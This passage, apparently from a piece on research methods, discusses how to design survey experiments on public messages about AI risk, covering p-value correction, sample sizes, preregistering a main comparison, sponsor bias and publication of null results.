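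An experiment with many outcomes needs corrected p-values, like those Hoes and Gilardi used for the 69 hypotheses they registered across three studies. But correction makes real effects harder to detect. With six outcomes and a Bonferroni correction, the sample needed to detect a difference of 0.10 rises from 1,570 to about 2,420 people per group. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance. Here, they should compare worry about losing control of AI between people who read that AI is error-prone and dangerous and people who read that it is capable and dangerous.

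Campaign groups with an interest in the result have paid for much of the research on AI messages. A sponsor could write a gripping text for the framing it prefers and a dull one for the other, or publish only the results it likes. One remedy is for people on each side to write their own texts. Gary Marcus could write about AI's errors and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about loss of control, with both revising until outsiders rate the drafts equally vivid and believable.

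Academics also leave out results. Coppock cites a study of an American program that runs survey experiments for social scientists. The study found that researchers were far less likely to write up null results. To prevent this, a journal could agree to publish the AI experiment based on its plan, before anyone collects the data.
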